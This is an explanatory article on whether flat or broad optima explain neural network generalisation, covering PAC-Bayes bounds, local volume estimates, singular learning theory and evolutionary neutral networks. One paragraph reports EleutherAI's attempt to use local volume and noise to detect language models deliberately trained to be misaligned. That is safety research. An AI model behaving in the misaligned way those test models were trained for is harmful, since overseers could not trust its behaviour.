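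Hebbar accepted much of this. He had meant to address only networks with more parameters than constraints, and he considered the post's real content to be the claim about ReLUs, which does depend on how networks work. But he no longer believed that the exact form of that claim mattered for practical networks. An approximate form, with something like a low determinant instead of low rank, seemed salvageable to him, but he doubted its value. Overall, he thought the post had not held up well.

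### The XOR experiment

Even if the geometry were right, search might not favour the solution sets with the most dimensions. Gillen and colleagues tested this on XOR, a task with two binary inputs whose correct output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. XOR has only four possible examples and their smallest network had 9 parameters, so that network's Hessian has at least five zero eigenvalues at every exact solution. They trained this network and wider ones 150 times each from different random starting points, and counted the Hessian's near-zero eigenvalues at the end of each run.

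They expected most runs to end with the maximum number of flat directions, but the counts formed a fairly symmetrical distribution that peaked slightly below the maximum, and the maximum became rarer as the networks grew wider. Similarly, Hebbar had found that in networks with about 20 parameters and four examples, the dimension of the solution set poorly predicted which solution training would find. In further experiments on very small datasets, he found rank-deficient solutions less often as he added parameters.

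Gillen and colleagues offered several possible explanations. One is that a solution set with fewer dimensions can still attract a full-dimensional region of starting points, as the line in the ReLU example does with a quarter of them. Their prediction had assumed that such a set attracts almost none, just as a line covers no area in a plane. Another is that random values in the free parameters might tend to produce Hessians of high rank.

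Solution sets with slightly fewer dimensions than the largest may also be more numerous. Swapping two hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged, so a solution with ten units that all do different jobs has 10!, or about 3.6 million, equivalent copies. If five of the units are idle and interchangeable, the number falls to about 30,000. Gillen and colleagues saw a possible link to the asymptotic equipartition property, which holds for long random sequences. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a run almost always contains around 60 heads, because far more sequences have about that many. Similarly, the largest solution sets could be too few to matter.

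Bushnaq thought they might be counting the wrong thing. He argued that the width of a basin's walls, as well as the size of its floor, attracts a search process. A narrow cylindrical hole with a flat bottom may be harder to fall into than a wide, sloping pit whose bottom is a single point. He asked whether the solutions with the most flat directions also had unusually large curvatures in the other directions, which would make their walls steep. The post has no answer, and four examples are too few to show what happens in large networks. But the result is evidence against using the dimension alone to predict what training will find.

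### Why volume needs a prior

Volume would reflect both the extent of the lowest-loss region and how steeply the loss rises around it, but the plain volume of a solution set is nearly always zero or infinite. In the earlier model a + bx, the line of exact solutions has zero area, and the strip around it where the loss is below 0.25 has infinite area.

We can get a finite answer by replacing volume with probability. A prior is a probability distribution over parameter settings, fixed before training, such as the bell curve from which engineers draw the initial weights. If a and b are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they land in the strip about 11 per cent of the time. This probability stays the same if we relabel the parameters and convert the prior to match, but it depends on which prior we choose. With a standard deviation of 10, it falls to about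 3 per cent.

Gillen and colleagues proposed a more general measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a posterior Q and the prior P. They took Q to be the distribution of parameter settings that training produces from random starting points. KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(q/p) over settings drawn from Q, where q and p are the probability densities of Q and P. If P is uniform over some region and Q is uniform over a fraction f of it, the divergence is ln(1/f).

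Suppose a model has ten parameters between 0 and 1, and the data confine three of them to intervals of length 0.001 and leave the other seven free. Then f is one billionth and the divergence is 20.7 nats, or 6.9 for each constrained parameter. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The divergence therefore behaves like a count of the constrained parameters, weighted by how precisely the data fix them.

It also gives an exact sense in which a larger posterior means a shorter description. Gillen and colleagues called this "kind of a vacuous argument", because the prior defines how long a description is. We still need to explain why a neural network's prior assigns short descriptions to the functions that generalise.

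### What the PAC-Bayes bound proves

The same divergence appears in a theorem about generalisation, the PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this version:

KL(ê‖e) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)] / (m − 1).

It concerns a randomised classifier, which draws a fresh set of parameters from Q for every prediction.

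- m is the number of training examples, drawn independently from one distribution.
- ê is the classifier's average error rate on those examples, and e is its expected error rate on new examples from the same distribution.
- KL(ê‖e) is the divergence between two biased coins with these error rates, ê·ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê)·ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e)). It is zero if the rates are equal and grows as they move apart.
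- P is the prior, which must not depend on the training examples. Q may depend on them in any way.
- δ is the permitted probability that an unrepresentative training sample makes the bound fail.

If training error is low throughout a large region around the trained network, one can spread Q over that region, which keeps KL(Q‖P) small. The right-hand side is then small, so the error on new examples must be close to the training error.

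Dziugaite and Roy applied this to networks that sorted 55,000 images of handwritten digits into two groups, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They centred P on each network's random initial weights, which don't depend on the images. Q was a bell curve with a separate width for each parameter, and they adjusted its centre and widths to make the bound as low as possible.

One network had 471,000 parameters, a training error of 2.8 per cent under Q, and a divergence of 5,144 nats. With δ = 0.025, the right-hand side of the inequality is about 0.094, and the largest error rate that satisfies it is about 16 per cent. Fixing one parameter to one part in a thousand takes about 6.9 nats, so 5,144 nats would fix about 745 parameters that precisely. The data therefore constrain most of the 471,000 very loosely.

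Across six networks with up to 2.4 million parameters, the bounds on the error rate ranged from 16 to 22 per cent, while the actual error rates were about 3 per cent. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, which leave nothing to generalise, the divergence rose to about 201,000 nats and the bound exceeded 100 per cent. So the measure distinguished a network that had learned something from one that had only memorised, although the bounds were loose.

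This theorem gives the firmest link so far between a kind of breadth and generalisation, and KL(Q‖P) doesn't change when we relabel the parameters. But the guarantee covers the randomised classifier, not the single network that SGD produced. It is also only an upper limit, so a network with a large divergence may still generalise well. And the theorem doesn't imply that search finds regions where the bound is low.

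### Measuring the region around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured such regions directly. They defined the local volume of a network as the probability that random initial weights would land in a particular region around it. The region contains every point that one can reach from the network in a straight line while its behaviour stays nearly the same. By "nearly the same" they meant that the output probabilities differ from the original ones by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence on average. (This divergence compares two networks' predictions, while the one in the PAC-Bayes bound compares distributions over parameters.)

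The method picks a random direction, searches for the distance r at which the behaviour has changed too much, and repeats this for many directions. With n parameters, each direction contributes a volume proportional to rⁿ, and averaging these contributions gives the total volume. Because some regions have infinite volume, Scherlis and Belrose weighted each point by the probability of drawing it as an initial weight setting. In their digit images, for example, some pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value.

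Because the radius is raised to the power n, a radius that is 1 per cent longer gives about 21,000 times the volume when there are 1,000 parameters. A few rare, very flat directions can therefore account for nearly all of the total volume, and random sampling almost always misses them. The estimator is correct on average, but in practice its result is nearly always too low, by millions of orders of magnitude in large networks.

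Scherlis and Belrose reduced the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the extra weight. They found those directions using the record of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps during training. The chance of overestimating by a factor of 10^m is at most 1 in 10^m, so a higher estimate is better and every result is in effect a lower bound.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimated a probability of 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). This is equivalent to fixing each of the model's roughly 31 million parameters to almost 12 decimal digits, but computers usually store a weight to about seven digits at most. So either the estimate is still far too low, or many of the trained weights lie well outside the range of likely initial values. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledged that they did not know how close their estimates were to the truth.

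Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute numbers. The local volume of Pythia fell steadily during training, as one would expect if a model that has learned more takes longer to describe. An image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, trained to fit its training data while doing badly on a separate "poison" set of images, ended with a smaller local volume than a normal one. Its volume had been larger for much of training, but the order reversed at about 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images began to diverge from its performance on the poison set.

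These comparisons use the absolute size of a region, which singular learning theory leaves out for reasons discussed in the next section. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses "volume" in another sense: of all networks with no training errors, the share that do well on new data, estimated by random sampling.

Local volume alone doesn't determine which of two networks generalises better. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different amounts of data and measured the volume of the region around each in which the loss on one small dataset stayed low. On two standard image datasets, the networks trained only on the small dataset had the largest regions but generalised far worse than those trained on more data. This is consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the error of broad solutions but doesn't rule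 out narrow ones that generalise well.

Fan and colleagues used an estimator without the correction for rare flat directions, and their estimates rose as they sampled more directions. They argued that the differences between networks were large enough to preserve the ranking, which stayed the same with as few as 50 directions.

EleutherAI, where Scherlis and Belrose developed their method, later tested whether local volume tracks a network's complexity. Untrained networks with more layers and larger weights should compute more complex functions and so have smaller volumes, but the measurements did not show this. In networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), volume generally fell during training but did not predict how they learned. Networks had similar volumes whichever of two activation functions they used, but those using one of the functions were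 more likely to suddenly begin generalising long after they had fitted the training data.

In another test, EleutherAI used local volume to try to detect language models deliberately trained to be misaligned. It expected these models' behaviour to change more than that of ordinary models when it added noise to their weights. On average, their behaviour changed slightly less, and local volume was a mediocre detector whether high or low volume was treated as the sign of misalignment. Adding noise to the models' internal activations did separate the misaligned models from the ordinary ones. After these results, EleutherAI had no plans to continue with local volume and turned to measuring how a model's behaviour changes with its training data, on the grounds that individual parameters have no interpretable meaning.

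## Does singular learning theory supply the missing definition?

Local volume is the size of a single region, and it depends on the tolerance and the prior. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, instead uses the rate at which this volume shrinks as the tolerance falls towards zero.

### The rate at which volume shrinks

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near an optimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. If the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, then for small ε

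V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient (from here on, λ no longer stands for an eigenvalue). c is a constant, and the multiplicity m is a whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out.

For the loss w², the values of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum run from −√ε to √ε. The width of this interval is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶, which the second derivative cannot distinguish because it is zero at the minimum for both.

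| Loss | λ | Width at ε = 0.0001 | Width at ε = 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| w⁶ | 1/6 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

With d parameters and positive curvature in every direction, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ is d/2 and the determinant of the Hessian affects only c. A direction in which the loss stays constant adds nothing to λ. In a smooth valley with curved walls, λ is therefore half the number of curved directions, and it gives the same information as the dimension of the solution set. λ gives more information than the dimension where the loss rises more slowly than quadratically, or where valleys cross.

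The loss w₁⁴w₂⁶ is zero on both axes. Near a point with w₁ = 0 and w₂ away from zero, the factor w₂⁶ barely changes and the loss rises like w₁⁴, so λ is 1/4. On the other axis, where w₂ = 0, λ is 1/6. It is also 1/6 where the axes cross, because the wider valley, along w₂ = 0, accounts for most of the low-loss volume there. If the exponents are equal, as in w₁²w₂², λ is the same at the crossing as on the axes, but m rises from 1 to 2 and the logarithmic factor in the volume makes the crossing broader.

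A smooth relabelling with a smooth inverse stretches small volumes by a bounded factor, which changes c but not λ. Rescaling also leaves λ unchanged. In the (ab − 1)² example, the strip of low loss is ten times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but λ is 1/2 at both points.

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and every small change to the parameters has a detectable effect. Other models are singular. Neural networks are singular, if only because their layers can be rescaled without changing the predictions. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, agreed in a 2024 podcast interview (AXRP episode 31) that this alone would be "a boring technical thing". He finds the theory interesting because different regions of parameter space can have different symmetries, depending on how the network models the data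 there.

### What a Bayesian learner prefers

A Bayesian learner reweights all parameter settings instead of searching among them. It starts with a prior and multiplies the weight of each setting by the probability that setting gave to the data, which produces the posterior. If the loss is the average negative log-probability per example, this factor is e^(−n·loss) after n examples.

Consider the region around an optimum with loss L. Settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n lose nearly all their weight, and those within about 1/n keep most of it. By the volume law with m = 1, the survivors occupy a volume proportional to n^(−λ). The region's total weight is then roughly e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

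F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

The region with the lowest free energy gets the most weight. If two optima have equal loss and their coefficients differ by 1, the one with the lower coefficient gets about n times as much weight. *Patterning* (2026) follows Watanabe in calling this preference internal model selection.

When the losses differ, the preference can reverse as data accumulate. Suppose solution A has loss 0 and coefficient 10, and solution B has loss 0.01 and coefficient 2.

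| Examples | F for A | F for B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69.1 | 23.8 | B |
| 7,100 | 88.7 | 88.7 | Neither |
| 10,000 | 92.1 | 118.4 | A |

The odds shift quickly, from even at about 7,100 examples to about 90 to 1 in favour of A at 7,600. Watanabe described such reversals as phase transitions.

The coefficient also determines how well the learner predicts. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains that the learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples. With λ = 10 and 10,000 examples, the excess is 0.001. In a regular model with d parameters, the excess would be d/(2n), so a singular model with a small λ can predict well even if it has many parameters.

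The argument that broad optima generalise requires a single measure of breadth that predicts both what learning favours and what generalises. For a Bayesian learner, λ provides this missing measure. The standard results assume that examples are drawn independently from one distribution and, in their basic form, that some parameter setting reproduces that distribution exactly.

### Estimating the coefficient near a trained network

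Training yields one network, not a posterior over networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) therefore restricts the volume to a small ball around a particular minimum w\*. The exponent within that ball is the local learning coefficient.

They estimate it by sampling. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) takes gradient steps with random noise added to each one. Starting from w\*, it wanders through nearby settings and visits each with a probability roughly proportional to exp(−nβ·loss − ½γ·distance²). The product nβ determines how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and γ acts like a spring that holds it near w\*. The estimate is

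nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w\*).

One-parameter examples show why this works. If the loss is w^(2k) and there is no spring, the average of nβ·w^(2k) is exactly 1/(2k), which is the learning coefficient. Samples spread further from the minimum when k is larger, but their loss rises less.

Deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, are among the few large models whose learning coefficients are known, and estimates of those coefficients can be accurate. *The Local Learning Coefficient* applies the estimation method to deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and to image classifiers and transformer language models. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the method to reinforcement learning.

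For most other networks, nobody knows the exact learning coefficient. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finds the exact value, but only for polynomials in two variables. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper bounds for three-layer networks at singular points, where an earlier formula did not directly apply.

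*The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* (2024) gives cruder bounds that cover any network. If the network has d parameters and a Hessian of rank r, its coefficient lies between r/2 and r/2 + (d − r)/4. Each curved direction contributes 1/2, and each direction without curvature contributes at most 1/4, because near a minimum the loss in that direction can rise no faster than the fourth power of distance. For a million parameters and a rank of 10,000, the bounds are 5,000 and 252,500.

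Sampling errors are hard to spot when the correct values are unknown. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested samplers on deep linear networks and on the attention heads of a transformer. It found that standard SGLD can produce plausible but inaccurate results without obvious warning when its steps are too large. A version that adapts the step size to each parameter worked over a wider range of settings, and its failures were easy to detect because it returned invalid numbers.

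### Compression in the Pythia models

If λ measures breadth, Wentworth's expectation that broad optima compress information becomes testable. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, first proved a version of it. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a model, and the sender transmits a parameter setting and then the data, encoded with that setting's predictions. They showed that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by only about λ ln n nats, because the setting only needs to be precise enough to keep the excess loss near 1/n. The region of such settings fills a fraction of about n^(−λ) of parameter space, so specifying it takes about λ ln n nats.

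They then measured compression in Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. A larger low-loss region should allow coarser rounding. Their rough argument predicts that the number of bits needed per parameter should grow in proportion to λ/d.

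As training went on, the estimated coefficient rose and the models tolerated less rounding. Urdshals and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relation with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), but they included only selected ranges of checkpoints.

This is weaker evidence than the R² suggests. Both quantities rise with training, so each would correlate with almost anything else that does. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted the rounding threshold against the training step instead of the coefficient, the curves looked similar. A stronger test would compare networks that have different coefficients at the same stage of training.

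Other forms of compression gave mixed results. The coefficient mostly rose as models became harder to compress by splitting their matrices into smaller ones, except late in the largest model's training, when the relation flattened. Models with higher coefficients tolerated less noise when the noise was proportional to each weight, but showed no such clear pattern when the noise was the same size for every weight. The results of removing attention heads were too irregular to compare.

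The absolute numbers are also hard to believe. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. They changed with β, and the value of β that the theory recommends made the sampling unstable. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30, so by the formula for the estimate, a coefficient of 100 means the sampled networks' average loss was 3.3 above the trained network's. That increase is more than six times the tolerance in the rounding test and far above the small losses at which the volume law holds. The estimates may still rank checkpoints of one model correctly, which is how Urdshals and colleagues used them.

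### Backup parts also make a solution broad

A network with a low coefficient does not necessarily use fewer parts to perform its task. Suppose a system has two components whose errors are u and v, both between −1 and 1. The loss could depend on them in three ways.

| Design | Loss | λ | Area with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components must be right | u² + v² | 1 | 0.0003 |
| One component does the work, the other is idle | u² | 1/2 | 0.04 |
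| Each component backs up the other | u²v² | 1/2, with m = 2 | 0.22 |

The system with a backup uses both components, yet its coefficient is as low as that of the system with an idle part, and its region of low loss is more than five times as large. In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet (2024) argued more generally that the simplicity preference of Bayesian learning goes beyond a preference for short descriptions. In one setting, he found that it includes a preference for correcting errors while a computation runs.

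This is compatible with the coding theorem of Urdshals and colleagues because their code length measures how precisely the parameters must be specified, not the number of working parts. With a backup, the sender can describe both components less precisely. But this weakens the inference from breadth to compression in Wentworth's sense, where a system keeps a short summary of its inputs. Nobody knows whether training neural networks favours error correction. In the discussion of *Simple versus Short*, one suggested example was the "backup heads" of transformers, which are attention heads that take over when others stop working.

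### From Bayesian learning to SGD

The theorems describe a Bayesian posterior, but engineers train networks with SGD. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper that favours the theory, concedes that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable parameters. Urdshals and colleagues recount earlier work on a small network in which the loss fell while the learning coefficient rose, both as a Bayesian learner received more data and as SGD took more steps. The theory explains this pattern for the Bayesian learner, but for SGD it has only been observed.

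Some researchers think the gap between SGD and Bayesian inference is small. According to *Math for AI safety*, Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimisers as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) modelled late training as diffusion through a porous material. They concluded that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior that accounts for which regions SGD can reach. A tempered posterior gives the data more or less influence than Bayes' rule would.

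Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied how a noisy learner moves once it has reached the solution set, assuming that the noise is equally strong in every direction and the step size tends to zero. By his calculation, a learner that starts in the narrower valley of w₁⁴w₂⁶, where λ is 1/4, drifts towards the point where the two valleys cross, because its valley widens in that direction. The pull grows without limit as the learner gets closer. The learner then enters the valley with λ = 1/6 and stays there.

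In general, the candidate process moves through regions with successively lower coefficients until it reaches the lowest one connected to its starting point. A region with an even lower coefficient has no effect if a ridge separates it from that starting point. Larsson identified the limiting motion within each region but did not prove that the learner converges to it. He also assumed an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and actual SGD noise differs between directions. His coefficients describe the loss on a fixed training set, while Watanabe's results on generalisation concern the loss over the whole distribution.

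Joar Skalse, one of the theory's critics, does not press this objection. A study by Skalse, Louis and others compared how often SGD arrives at each function with that function's Bayesian posterior probability, and he regards SGD and Bayesian inference as quite similar in practice. A commenter on his critique disagreed, arguing that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise their examples even though they could find the general rule. Another replied that a Bayesian learner would also sometimes memorise. Settling the disagreement would require comparing how often each memorises.

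### Finite data and the constant factor

The volume law holds in the limit of small ε, and so of large n. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that real networks may never get near this limit. A small change to the loss can remove an exact singularity. Adding 0.01w² to the loss w⁴ changes λ from 1/4 to 1/2, but the added term is larger than w⁴ only when |w| < 0.1, where both terms are below 0.0001. With far fewer than 10,000 examples, a learner would behave as if λ were still 1/4. In a large network, small imperfections of this kind should remove nearly all the degeneracy, except what comes from exact symmetries such as rescaling.

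One could instead measure the rate of shrinkage at the tolerance the data justify, which is close to what sampling does in practice. But the coefficient then depends on the tolerance, and a smooth relabelling of the parameters can change it, because it is exactly invariant only as the tolerance goes to zero.

Vaintrob gives two cases in which he thinks the theory fails even for Bayesian learners. In one analysis of modular addition, a wide network in effect draws each neuron's weights at random from a fixed distribution. The leading term of the free energy comes from that distribution, not from any single singular point. His other case is approximating a matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory works if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, singular values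 tend to decline gradually, so no gap separates "zero" from "not zero". He still values the experiments, but as measurements of thermodynamic quantities such as heat capacity, which don't require singularities.

The limit also leaves out the constant c. Taking the negative logarithm of the volume gives λ ln(1/ε) − ln c (for m = 1). The first term eventually dominates as ε shrinks, but it grows only logarithmically. Suppose one solution has a coefficient lower by 1, but its region is 2 per cent narrower in each of 1,000 directions. Its c is then about 590 million times smaller, so it overtakes the other solution only after about 590 million examples.

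Defenders of the theory reply that a difference in dimension eventually outweighs any constant, just as a solid ball has more volume than a disc of any size. They add that constants have to be enormous to matter. But enormous constants arise easily in high dimensions. Scherlis and Belrose's local volume does include the constant c.

### Why a low coefficient need not mean a sensible function

Skalse's main objection, made in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), is that nothing in the theory links a low learning coefficient to a simple function. This objection would stand even if SGD were exactly Bayesian. He accepts that enough data would rule out every function that generalises poorly, so the objection concerns learning from limited data. His example was a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters, in which the constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product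 of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. He claimed that, given only the data point (1, 1), this model would favour complicated polynomials.

Murfet was unsure that the coefficients came out that way, and direct calculation supports his doubt. Each of the five terms contributes 1/2 whatever its value, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial that the model can express. But he agreed that one could construct a model with the property Skalse wanted. One example is f(x) = a + (1 + c³)x⁴, which can fit the point (1, 1) with either f(x) = 1 or f(x) = x⁴. For settings that compute almost exactly the constant function, λ is 1. Around x⁴, where c = 0, λ is only 2/3 because cubing c makes the function insensitive to small changes in it. The learner therefore gives more weight to functions close to x⁴, only because of how the model was written.

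Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all. He accepted that it was still an open question why neural networks do so on real data. An answer would have to include something specific about neural networks, and the theory had exact or approximate coefficients for only a few simple kinds. He still saw progress in reducing the question to why networks have low coefficients on natural data.

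Skalse also wrote that the theory ignores the map from parameters to functions. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* answered that the theory takes the map into account, since changing the map changes the coefficient. Foré is right about the calculation, and the x⁴ example depends on it. But the theory does not establish which maps give low coefficients to the functions people would consider simple. Skalse thinks neural networks' maps almost certainly tend to do this, and Liam Carroll, who wrote an introduction to the theory, expects much the same in practice, but neither offered a proof.

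In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq tries to supply the connection through algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Its ideal learner, Solomonoff induction, is Bayesian learning over all computer programs. If every program is T bits long and a task needs only K of those bits, the other T − K can take any value. A fraction 2^(−K) of all programs then does the task, so simple programs take up more of the space without any explicit preference for them. A network with free parameters has a larger volume for the same reason.

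Bushnaq derived a bound for Bayesian learners with a uniform prior over a network's parameters. For any reference setting w\* and any tolerance ε, the learner's total loss over n predictions, in bits, is at most

total loss of w\* + nε + log₂(total volume / volume of settings that match w\*).

A setting matches w\* if its log-probabilities differ from those of w\* by at most ε on every possible input. If the matching settings fill one billionth of the space, the last term is 30 bits in total, however many predictions are made.

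The bound holds for any amount of data and does not require the inputs to come from one distribution, so it covers changes in the environment, which Watanabe's standard results do not. But the matching region must be broad in a stricter sense, because a setting has to agree with w\* on all inputs rather than on average over the training data. The learner also keeps updating as new data arrive, and just after a change it can make some of the errors the bound allows. For a large network, the last term could be very large.

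To answer Skalse, one would also need to know that short programs occupy large volumes in a network's parameter space. Bushnaq conjectured that some kinds of network can imitate any bounded computer with little overhead, but he expects this to be false for arbitrary architectures and could not prove it for transformers that write out their reasoning. The difficulty is that a program's spare bits can take any value, while a network's unused parameters are still somewhat constrained. For example, a very negative bias switches off a spare ReLU unit and lets its other weights vary a good deal, but the bias must stay negative and the weights must not grow large enough to overcome it. Each spare unit therefore reduces the volume somewhat.

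## Where has a preference for broad optima been proved?

The theorems of singular learning theory describe a learner that weighs every parameter setting at once. Mathematicians have also proved results about processes that have to search, in the theory of evolution and in the study of the binary perceptron, a very simple neural network. In both fields, the definition of breadth, the process and the conclusion are all explicit.

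### Neutral networks

A neutral network is a set of equally fit genotypes linked by single mutations. The mutational robustness of a genotype is the share of its possible single mutations that are neutral, meaning they don't change its fitness. Measured fitness values are never exactly equal, so *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) counts a mutation as neutral if it changes fitness by less than a chosen tolerance. This makes Wentworth's October definition exact by specifying which changes are small (single mutations) and how much harm counts as little (less than the tolerance).

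*Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) works out where on such a network a population ends up. In its model, M individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and each copy mutates at one random position with probability μ. Genotypes outside the network are much less fit, so mutants that leave it soon die out.

Let Pₛ be the share of the surviving population with genotype s. Once these shares have settled down, they satisfy

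sum of Pₜ over the neutral neighbours t of s = ρ · Pₛ.

The shares therefore form an eigenvector of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every pair of genotypes one mutation apart and a 0 elsewhere. Population shares can't be negative, and in a connected network only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue meets that condition, so ρ must be the largest eigenvalue. Summing the equation over all s shows that ρ is also the average number of neutral neighbours per individual. Dividing ρ by the number of possible mutations gives the population's average robustness.

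Suppose a network consists of a hub and four neutral neighbours, which have no neutral neighbours except the hub. If the population were spread evenly over the five genotypes, the average number of neutral neighbours would be (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6. The largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix is 2. In the corresponding eigenvector, the hub has a third of the population and each neighbour has a sixth, so the average is 4/3 + 4/6 = 2. The hub has a larger share because fewer of its offspring die from mutations.

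This preference requires a large population. If Mμ is far below 1, nearly everyone has the same genotype at any one time, and the population moves one step when a neutral mutant occasionally takes over. Van Nimwegen and colleagues compare this to a blind ant that tries a random direction and stays where it is if that way is blocked. The ant spends no more time at the hub than at any other genotype, so its long-run average is 1.6.

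They tested both predictions by simulating RNA molecules of 18 letters that had to fold into a particular shape. The neutral network had 51,028 sequences, which averaged 12.0 neutral neighbours out of a possible 54, and its largest eigenvalue was about 15.7. The simulated populations averaged about 12.0 neutral neighbours when Mμ was below 1 and reached 15.7 once it exceeded about 500. Robustness was then 31 per cent higher than if the population had spread evenly over the network.

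The theorem does not include the size of the network. For example, eight genotypes might be arranged like the corners of a cube, each with three neutral neighbours, while 1,000 equally fit genotypes form a separate chain in which nearly all have two neutral neighbours. The largest eigenvalue is 3 for the cube and just under 2 for the chain. A large population therefore loses fewer offspring and grows faster on the cube, even though the chain has 125 times as many genotypes.

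Robustness must also be at least partly heritable to evolve. *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (2015), which extends the theory to arbitrary patterns of mutation and selection, shows that robustness cannot evolve under the "house-of-cards" model, where a mutant's characteristics do not depend on its parent's. The original theorem also assumes that all single mutations are equally likely. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) points out that this is false even in the laboratory, where a common method of copying DNA with errors turns A into G more often than into C. The study ignored this bias when it estimated that the largest eigenvalue for its protein was 51 per cent of the number of possible mutations.

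### When a lower, flatter peak wins

So far all the survivors have been equally fit. To compare peaks of different heights, suppose a genotype has replication rate w, each copy carries U new mutations on average, and a share v of mutations is neutral while the rest are lethal. If mutations occur independently, the chance that a copy has no lethal one is e^(−U(1−v)), so the strain grows at the rate

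w · e^(−U(1−v)).

A sharp peak with w = 10 and v = 0 competes with a flat peak with w = 8 and v = 0.6.

| Mutations per copy (U) | Sharp peak | Flat peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.37 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 5.4 |

The two peaks are equal when 0.6U = ln(10/8), or U ≈ 0.37. Above that rate, the flat peak outcompetes the other, even though its best genotype copies itself more slowly.

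According to Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, population geneticists long overlooked this effect. A 1966 result gave a population's average fitness as e^(−U) times that of its fastest replicator, whatever the landscape, which is the formula above with v = 0. The original paper stated the assumption that the fastest replicator has no neutral mutations, but many later arguments relied on the result as if it were general.

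Real mutations also range from harmless to lethal. Suppose the growth rate at distance x from a peak is K − ½hx², where K is the peak's height and h is its curvature, and mutation spreads the population with variance s² per unit of time. The population settles into a bell curve around the peak and grows at the rate K − ½s√h. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) treats peaks of this kind and notes that a population on a very high but sharp peak can die out. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives a similar trade-off between height and sharpness for bell-shaped peaks.

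With several parameters and equal mutation in every direction, the penalties add up, so the relevant sharpness is the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's eigenvalues, rather than the determinant, the trace or the largest eigenvalue. In the earlier pair of optima, one has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1 and the other has 2 and 2. The sums are about 3.5 and 2.8, so at equal height selection favours the second, although its region of low loss has only half the area. This measure also avoids the problem of reparametrisation, because stretching a coordinate by a factor of ten multiplies s by ten and divides √h by ten, which leaves the penalty unchanged. The mutation process in effect supplies the metric that we would have to choose in a purely geometric definition.

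### The digital organisms

Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and colleagues tested the trade-off in a 2001 experiment published as "survival of the flattest". Their digital organisms were computer programs that copied themselves with random errors and competed for processor time. The researchers derived two populations from each of 40 ancestors. Caltech reported at the time that they changed only the mutation rate, making it four times as high in one population as in the other.

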